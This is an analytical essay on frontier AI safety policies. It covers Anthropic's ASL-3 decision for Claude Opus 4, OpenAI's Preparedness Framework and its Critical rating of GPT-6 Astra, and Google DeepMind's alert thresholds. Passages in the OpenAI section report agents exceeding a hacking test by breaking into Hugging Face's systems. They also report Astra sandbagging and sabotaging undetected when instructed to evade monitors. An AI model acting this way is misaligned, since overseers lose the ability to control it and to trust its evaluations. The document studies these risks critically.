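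Timing also differs, because the sea cannot rise by half a metre overnight, but a new model may be well beyond the trigger the first time anyone tests it. If the stronger safeguards take months to build, the company must either stop and wait or set the trigger low enough to leave time. A flood plan also depends on the next step still being possible when it is needed. Once a company has published a model's weights, or a thief has copied them, the company cannot get them back, so no later trigger will help.

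Most capability thresholds track only the model, but the hand-worked stress test depended just as much on how much harm got past the safeguards. An adaptive plan for the invented company would also monitor that harm, attackers' behaviour and the capabilities of rivals' models as signposts, each with its own trigger and response.

The same company usually chooses the trigger, takes the measurements and decides whether the threshold has been reached, and it can also rewrite the policy. Adaptive planners expect to revise their plans, so a change is not a fault in itself. But a company that has a finished model close to the threshold, and competitors about to release theirs, has a strong commercial reason to conclude that the old threshold was too low.

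## Claude Opus 4: safeguards applied because a danger could not be ruled out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, under a stronger set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The model was close to one of the company's thresholds, but Anthropic had not found that it needed these protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measure as a precaution, taken because the company "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3.

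### The rule then in force

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sorted safeguards into levels. Anthropic's models before Claude Opus 4 had all run under ASL-2, which included training a model to refuse dangerous requests and defending its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 applied to a model that reached the "significantly help" threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy defined this threshold by comparing what people with basic technical backgrounds could do with full access to the model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year. Anthropic said in a footnote that it was uncertain exactly where to put the threshold, and that it kept a confidential list of abilities it would consider concerning.

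To keep a model under ASL-2, the company had to make an affirmative case that the model was far enough below the threshold. The case had four parts:

1. A map of the most likely and most damaging routes to harm, with an argument that no important route was missing.
2. Tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills.
3. A demonstration that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out, even from a version without safety training.
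4. An informal forecast of how much the results might improve before the next round of testing.

If Anthropic could not make this case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This shifted the burden of proof, so ambiguous test results brought in the stronger safeguards under version 2.2. A rule that required tests to show a danger first would have left the weaker ones in place. Anthropic expected this to happen, and warned in another footnote of a possibly long period when models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold but it still could not rule out the risk.

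The burden of proof was lighter than in the Wingspread statement, because Anthropic had to justify only the use of weaker safeguards, and only to itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, made the decision, then shared it with the board and an outside trust that the company consults.

The company had also given itself more room for judgement over time. Until October 2024 its policy relied on tests chosen in advance and a sixfold buffer. Anthropic dropped both, arguing that its best tests changed too often to fix beforehand and that nobody could yet justify a precise buffer. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the ASL-3 announcement on 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that the company no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated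 insiders. Anthropic said the threats in question did not warrant such protection, but it made the change just before it had to meet the standard.

### The weapons-planning trial

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic distinguished rule-out tests, meant to show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, meant to show that it has crossed one. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

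The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet-only group scored 25% on average (± 13) and the Opus 4 group 63% (± 13), an uplift of 2.53×. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

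In its threat analysis, Anthropic had concluded that uplift of 2.8× or less would be acceptable and that 5× or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the 2.8× limit to rule out the danger.

That was reasonable given how imprecise the trial was. If the ± figures are margins of error for the group averages, the true uplift could be anywhere from about 1.3× to 6.3×. If they describe the spread between individual participants, the averages are more precise. But with about nine people in each group, one standard error in each direction still gives a range of roughly 2.0× to 3.3×, which includes values above and below the 2.8× threshold.

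The trial also could not have shown that the model was dangerous by the 5× standard. The internet group scored 25%, so even a perfect score for the Opus 4 group would have been an uplift of only 4×. Anthropic offered an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was also unreachable, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. The trial could therefore reassure the company or fail to reassure it, but a higher score would not have been a finding of danger.

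Still, few companies had run even a human trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and listed one only for Anthropic.

### The other tests

The remaining biological tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's line for concern | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks done by the model alone | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
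| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 |
| Virology questions with images | The average expert score, 22.1% | Above the line, like its predecessor |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Designing DNA orders that get past suppliers' screening | A workable design that also evades screening | No design did both |

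On one virology task, the best of Opus 4's five attempts scored above the threshold that was supposed to confirm the danger. On the weapons questions, it did slightly worse than the previous model, which had beaten the experts on 18 questions, and Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. The virology questions with images could no longer separate a dangerous model from a safe one, because the previous model had already outscored the experts. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that most public multiple-choice tests in this area have the same problem, because models soon approach the maximum score. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model over three days and reported substantially more risk in some parts of the route to a weapon, but they also saw errors that would have stopped many attackers.

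Anthropic's treatment of Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model tested at the same time, shows how much the conclusion "could not rule out" depended on judgement. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, also between the two lines, and its uplift in the planning trial was 1.70×. Anthropic decided it was below the threshold and released it under ASL-2. The results support treating the two models differently, but none of the published lines clearly separates them.

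More tests of the same kind would not have settled the question, because nobody knew what test scores implied about real attacks. Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge, and how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world. It used a probabilistic model for its best estimates of that translation. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) conceded that the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". Four months later, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) added that the company's own staff disagreed about how large the risk was, and even about whether anyone could meaningfully estimate it, which is deep uncertainty under the definition used earlier.

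### The safeguards and who paid for them

The central new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor what users send and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Slower systems looked for misuse after the fact, and outsiders could earn rewards for reporting ways around the defences. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* also lists more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because a model's weights are a very large file, these limits would make stealing them slow and give Anthropic a better chance of noticing.

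The safeguards had little effect on most users. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a research version on 5,000 conversations and found that it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system that refused 0.05% of real queries and needed much less computing. But these refusal rates are averages over all users, most of whom never ask about biology. Wrongful refusals mainly affect people whose legitimate work resembles what the classifiers are designed to detect.

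The safeguards also took up a lot of staff time. Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on carrying out the policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that they required help from many teams with other priorities. Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved this level of protection without something like the policy, but is "pretty uncertain" whether the goal was worth the effort.

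Anthropic had said that it might remove the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It kept them and extended them to later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns users that the filters may sometimes flag normal content.

### The laboratory trial of 2026

The planning trial tested what people could write down, but in 2025 there was almost no evidence on whether a model helps a beginner do the lab work itself. Anthropic had run a pilot with eight people in 2024 and seen no uplift, but the procedures were basic and all the participants, including those without Claude, did surprisingly well.

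A much larger trial followed, funded by the Frontier Model Forum and the non-profit Sentinel Bio, with Anthropic among its sponsors. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with safety classifiers off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

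Hong and colleagues preregistered completion of the three core tasks as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Other measures looked somewhat better for AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had more people reach each intermediate step, with few exceptions. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

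This is the best evidence so far on whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and it weakly suggests that it did not. Even the top of the pooled range is slightly below the 2.8× that Anthropic had called acceptable. The comparison is loose because success on a laboratory task is not the same as progress towards a weapon, but the laboratory result is closer to what Anthropic wanted to know than a score for a written plan.

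The null result is evidence against a large effect, however, but only weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers designed the trial assuming completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The volunteers also differed from the people in Anthropic's threshold definition. They had 39 four-hour sessions, while the definition allows up to a year, and they could not study the tasks at home. Four in ten of those with AI never uploaded an image to a model, although heavier use of the models did not predict success on the one task where the researchers could check. A determined attacker might get more out of the same model. But a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left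 out. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial also took long enough that stronger models appeared before it ended (GPT-5 joined in August 2025), and more had followed by the time the results came out in February 2026. A finding that mid-2025 models gave modest help to beginners could justify lifting the safeguards on Opus 4, but by then the more important decision was about its successors.

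Monitoring actual use has been no more conclusive. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off several users in 2026 over activity that resembled weapons research, without knowing whether they intended to make a weapon.

### A weak case for anyone else to act

When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had planned to change its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In a post about the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that the effort to persuade others had largely failed. Its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. It had taken precautions in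 such cases, but because it was uncertain, it had only "a weak external case" for collective action.

Karnofsky said that more than nine months after Anthropic activated the safeguards, and even after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold that a model would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for the warning to be convincing.

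The difficulty arises from the burden of proof, because Anthropic had promised to act unless it could show that its model was safe enough, while competitors and legislators had not. Someone who waits for proof of danger could reasonably conclude from 2.53×, 83% on one task and 17 out of 33 on another that there is nothing yet to act on. A cautious default can therefore protect the public from one company's model while doing little about other companies' models. Anthropic's approach did have some influence within the industry, where OpenAI made a similar decision about its ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

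### Precaution or a cautious default

Anthropic's rule fits Steel's general description of a precautionary principle because it specified a harm, a standard of evidence and a response. Of Stewart's four forms, it is closest to the one that requires the best available technology. It was less strict than maximin, under which a company considers only the worst outcome. Anthropic expected its safeguards to be imperfect, so releasing the model could still have led to an attack, and a company following maximin would not have released it.

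In its safeguards report, Anthropic also considered whether the ASL-3 standard required it to guard against every route to harm, however unlikely, or to stop every attempt. It rejected both readings, partly because they would impose burdens out of proportion to their benefits, and settled on significant obstacles along the most likely routes. But judging a route unlikely or a burden disproportionate requires some view of the probabilities. Anthropic therefore still relied informally on the estimate it said it could not make with confidence when it decided how strong the safeguards had to be.

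"A threshold rule with a cautious default" is therefore the more accurate label. Uncertainty about the lower threshold determined which safeguards the model would have, but did not put its release in doubt.

The policy also required Anthropic to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. Anthropic had not yet defined the ASL-4 safeguards, so if it had been unable to rule out that danger too, it would have had no finished standard to meet. The policy required it to restrict deployment when it could not show that its safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic concluded that the model was far below the ASL-4 threshold. Karnofsky, writing about the higher thresholds in general, recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not believe the company made unreasonable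 calls.

The Opus 4 decision is also a weak test of the rule because Anthropic had largely made it in advance. After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put the stronger protections on its next top model even if it had not established that they were necessary, so that it would be ready and could start improving them. The safeguards were nearly in place by the time the ambiguous results came in. Most decision rules recommend protection when it is ready and not very burdensome, as they did in the invented case, so the choice does not reveal which rule a company follows.

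Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model that Anthropic released in 2026, is a more revealing case because caution had greater drawbacks. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that at launch the company sent almost all biology questions, including harmless ones, to a weaker model, and that an update in August cut these diversions by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users and accepted it because misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic gave no probability of misuse to weigh against this certain drawback. That is closer to precaution than anything in the Opus 4 decision, although Anthropic still released the model.

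## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: measurability as a condition for tracking a risk

OpenAI applies its strictest safety rules only to dangers it can test for. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls these Tracked Categories and lists three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Dangers that OpenAI takes seriously but has no good test for go on a separate list for further study, and nothing on that list can block a release by itself.

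These rules come from version 2, dated 15 April 2025, which appears still to be in force in December 2026. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, but said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the rewriting had begun. No version 3 seems to have appeared since, so OpenAI's practice has changed more than its written framework.

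### The five criteria

A capability becomes a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those of 2021) could not produce the harm at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that kind of attacker.
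5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as it happens, or no feasible remedy could stop it.

The *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal document, sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, so an attack that killed 500 people would count under it but not under the *Preparedness Framework*.

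The path to harm must be plausible, but none of the criteria requires an estimate of its probability. The fourth criterion makes such an estimate nearly impossible, because a harm that existing tools could not have caused has no past cases to count. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that strong safeguards may be necessary against harms "that have never been realized".

In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "measurable" refers to what a model can do, so a risk can qualify for tracking even when its likelihood is deeply uncertain. A biological attack by a novice qualifies because testers can give a model laboratory problems, although nobody knows how many novices would attempt an attack. A catastrophe that nobody has described cannot qualify, because nobody can identify a causal path to it or design a test for it.

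The criteria also led OpenAI to drop persuasion, which was a category in the first version of the framework, from December 2023. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) led with the removal. OpenAI said that persuasion needs societal solutions and does not fit the criteria, citing its definition of severe harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced. The old Critical threshold described content that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest, and Mowshowitz doubts that any societal response could cope with that. Researchers can measure persuasion by experiment, so measurability was probably not the obstacle. The requirement that a catastrophe be sudden or irreversible is harder to meet, because manipulation may do its damage gradually.

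### High and Critical

Each Tracked Category has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases existing dangers, while one at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production process without a person |
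| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

A model rated High needs security controls while OpenAI develops it and adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Version 2 gives detailed examples of safeguards for High but none for Critical, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. Among the dangers it can test for, OpenAI therefore sets the strictest rules for those with the least precedent.

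OpenAI runs automated tests on a model, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

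### Dangers without a test

The list for further study has five Research Categories. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. Sandbagging means doing worse in tests than in real use. Autonomous replication covers models that survive, acquire resources and resist shutdown. The other two are undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to work on threat models and tests for all five and to publish summaries where feasible. It sets no capability thresholds for them, so no level of these capabilities requires it to withhold a model.

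Capabilities outside the Tracked Categories can still affect a release indirectly. If a model is rated High or Critical in a Tracked Category, the framework's listed responses include a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). The safeguards must also work despite any ability to undermine them that testers have found in the model. A dangerously autonomous model that isn't rated High or Critical in any Tracked Category would face neither requirement.

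Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are on the list because much of the information about them is classified. Governments understand them well, but OpenAI says nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. A risk can therefore fail the measurability criterion because OpenAI lacks information that others have.

There is a good argument for keeping untestable dangers out of the binding rules. A promise to withhold any model that is "too autonomous" would mean little without a test, because the people who wanted to release the model would also decide what "too autonomous" meant. If they took the promise literally, they might have to hold back every model, since they could never prove that a model lacks an ability they cannot measure. Adaptive plans have the same limitation. Flood planners, for example, cannot set a water level that triggers action unless they have a gauge to measure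 it.

The measurability condition leaves OpenAI with its weakest rules for the risks it knows least about. Mowshowitz argues that the whole point of such a framework is to track risks long before they become problems. The condition also gives OpenAI a reason not to develop a good test for autonomous replication, because doing so would bring that danger under rules that can delay its products. Version 2 sets no deadline for developing such a test.

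An incident in the summer of 2026 gave the critics some support. OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved, which chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributed to the company having underestimated what the model could do. The damage fell far short of the framework's definition of severe harm, and cybersecurity was already a Tracked Category. But the High level requires safeguards against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment", and it is doubtful that a test run counts. The agents' behaviour looked more like long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had promised only to study.

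OpenAI's response also weakens the argument that a rule needs a test for the particular danger it addresses. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Because the rule is triggered by general capability, nobody has to measure the model's tendency to escape control first. The company could presumably have adopted such a rule before the break-in. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

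### ChatGPT agent and the biology threshold

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as having High capability in biology while acknowledging it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had already set out plans in June for stronger safeguards as its models neared the High threshold, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

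OpenAI's decision resembles Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, but OpenAI's rule was looser. Anthropic had to act as though its model had crossed the threshold unless it could show otherwise. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework contains no such default. The Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and may conclude that a model that stays below the preset scores isn't High. OpenAI could therefore have classified its model as below High on ambiguous evidence without breaking its rules.

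The *Frontier Governance Framework* later cited the practice as an example of a safety margin. OpenAI wrote that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. This statement describes past practice and does not commit the company to doing the same in the future.

More than a year after ChatGPT agent, the evidence on biology was still inconclusive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High level, mostly about finding mistakes in laboratory work.

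| Test | Preset score | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

As a precaution, OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, because safety training can hide what a model knows. Astra reached three of the four preset scores, but it reached the third only because refusals were counted as correct. OpenAI also suspects that the last two tests have become too easy to be informative. It concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", but said laboratory trials might change that conclusion.

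Even the preset scores for the Critical level in biology are provisional. OpenAI introduced three new tests and said it was "difficult" to set a threshold for each. It based the thresholds partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all three thresholds. Biology meets the measurability criterion in that OpenAI can produce scores, but relating those scores to a real weapon still requires judgement.

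### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

Hacking ability is easier to test directly because testers can let a model attack real software on an isolated machine, but they can't safely let it make a pathogen. This helps explain why OpenAI went from suspicion to a finding on Astra in 25 days.

In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached that level.

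Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

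That is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, although the definition of Critical refers to "many" critical systems and the two expert-led examples involve a browser and an operating system. Astra also performed impressively on an outside test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on challenges involving real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each level. But neither model solved any challenge in the top tier.

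Even a perfect score would leave the risk uncertain. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model tries to carry out a whole attack without human help. AISI notes that the attacker starts with access to the network, and that the ranges lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected organisation. A model that takes over such a network has a dangerous ability, but the result is weak evidence about how often a real attacker would succeed, and it does not establish the probability of the severe harm the framework is meant to prevent.

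#### What the framework then required

OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI paused activities that did not meet its new security controls and extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it held back its largest training run until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls.

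Whether this satisfied the promise depends on when the promise took effect. If it took effect with the Critical rating, a full halt was never necessary, because OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and declared its safeguards sufficient in the same announcement. But if OpenAI had treated Astra as Critical on 7 August, when it could not rule that level out, the halt would have applied at once. OpenAI had taken this approach with ChatGPT agent at the High level, where the precaution was much less burdensome. OpenAI could reply that it was specifying the new safeguards as it went, and version 2 lets no outsider decide when they are specified well enough.

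OpenAI also wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It seems not to have done so, since it was still promising an update two weeks before the rating. The company therefore worked out its first safeguards for a Critical model when such a model was already nearly finished and waiting for release.

Astra came out on 3 September, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems. In tests where attackers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other systems check requests the model fails to refuse.

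Version 2 requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but doesn't state what refusal rate would be enough or how small the remaining risk must be. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the 2025 text clearer than its predecessor but said it "isn't much of a commitment" because it specifies no level of assurance. The Astra decision supports this criticism, since OpenAI tested the model's abilities extensively but made its final judgement about risk without a published limit.

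Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sandbag (deliberately underperform) without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses these results prominently, but sandbagging and undermining safeguards are Research Categories, for which the framework sets no thresholds.

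OpenAI had reasons to release Astra. The worrying results came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra otherwise complied with security restrictions better than its predecessor. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. A few days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

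### If a rival releases a comparable system

OpenAI's safeguards do less good if attackers can simply use another company's model. Under a clause in version 2, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
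- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause moves OpenAI from assessing absolute risk towards assessing marginal risk. The reasoning is the same as in the hypothetical release decision, where a rival's weaker safeguards made holding back less attractive. If anyone can download a rival's model that is just as good at attacks, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model mostly inconvenience its legitimate users.

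The first condition is the hardest to check. Two models can both test at the High level even though one is much more useful to an attacker or available in more places. To know whether weaker safeguards would add to the overall risk, OpenAI would have to estimate how many attackers would switch models and how much more they would achieve, which is the kind of estimate the capability thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary.

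The third condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of the most careless developer, but it requires little if that developer has almost none. If several companies adopted the same clause, one reckless release could lead them all to weaken their safeguards towards that level. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in *Path to Astra*, where it based its case for release on its own safeguards.

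Other companies' models can influence OpenAI's decisions even without the clause. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group is to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions do not apply to this instruction, so OpenAI could become more willing to accept a risk because of a rival's release without publicly acknowledging the change.

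## Google DeepMind's warning thresholds and the size of a safety margin

A company that waits for a model to become dangerous may find that its safeguards aren't ready. Google DeepMind tries to avoid this by setting a second, lower warning threshold. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its policy, it promised to test models often enough to "have notice" before they reached a dangerous level. The distance between the two thresholds is a safety margin, and its size depends on how wrong the tests could be.

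### Critical levels and alerts

The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, are critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set them, the company traces the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and works out the minimum abilities a model would need. The current levels cover weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, manipulation, and the acceleration or automation of AI research.

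A model reaches the weapons level if the uplift it gives to people with low to medium resources leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This definition is close to a risk threshold, but Google DeepMind gives no figure for the probability or severity of the harm.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than each critical level. An alert means a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The company runs this assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine the case for release.

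After an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and writes a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. But if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may change the alert threshold instead. Changing the threshold is reasonable after a false alarm, but the company itself decides whether the alarm was false.

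A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a written argument that safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. An internal body must accept the argument before the model's general release. The body may consider how likely misuse is, how often similar incidents have happened, and what rivals' models already offer. Google DeepMind also uses expected-value reasoning, without numbers, when it says that safeguards should be proportionate to a risk's expected impact, "balancing safety with innovation".

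Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, for harms that are significant but not severe. One of them applies to models so good at stealth and at understanding their own situation that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". In 2025, nearly the same words defined a critical level. The level is now only tracked, so a model that reaches it needs periodic risk assessments but no safety case. It is the only level defined by what the company cannot rule out, and it has no alert threshold of its own because the framework provides for those only below critical levels.

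### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

On 1 August 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that explores several lines of reasoning at once. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model had reached the alert threshold for weapons, but the company needed further study to decide whether it had reached the critical level. At the time, a model reached that level if it could significantly help a "low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols and so substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties.

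The model scored higher than its predecessors on three sets of multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind treats such knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for an attack. Specialists also graded longer answers and found them more detailed and sometimes more accurate than before. Some were potentially usable, but the model did not consistently get a user through all the steps where attackers are most likely to fail.

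The decision rested mainly on a smaller exercise. Eight experts from inside the company and seven from outside worked through attack scenarios with the model. They then estimated how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with its help, and how much time it would save. They disagreed about the attacker's chances without the model, but judged that the model was substantially more helpful than web searches in some parts of the process. Google DeepMind published neither the experts' estimates nor the level that would have triggered the alert, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the safety margin was left.

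Google DeepMind could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level, so it took what it called a "precautionary approach". It blocked dangerous answers, limited how much people could use the model, and had software and human reviewers look for misuse. The company expected building a weapon to require many interactions over a long period, which would give the reviewers more chances to notice. An internal council reviewed a safety case before launch. The security of the model's weights already met the standard for the critical level, so it needed no changes.

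Deep Think had also reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but in that case the company concluded that it was below the critical level. The model had solved only 3 of the 13 hardest challenges in one set of hacking tests and 4 of 12 in another. These failures are informative because the hard challenges resemble real attacks. The biology tests were less reassuring because they included no complete attack for the model to fail at.

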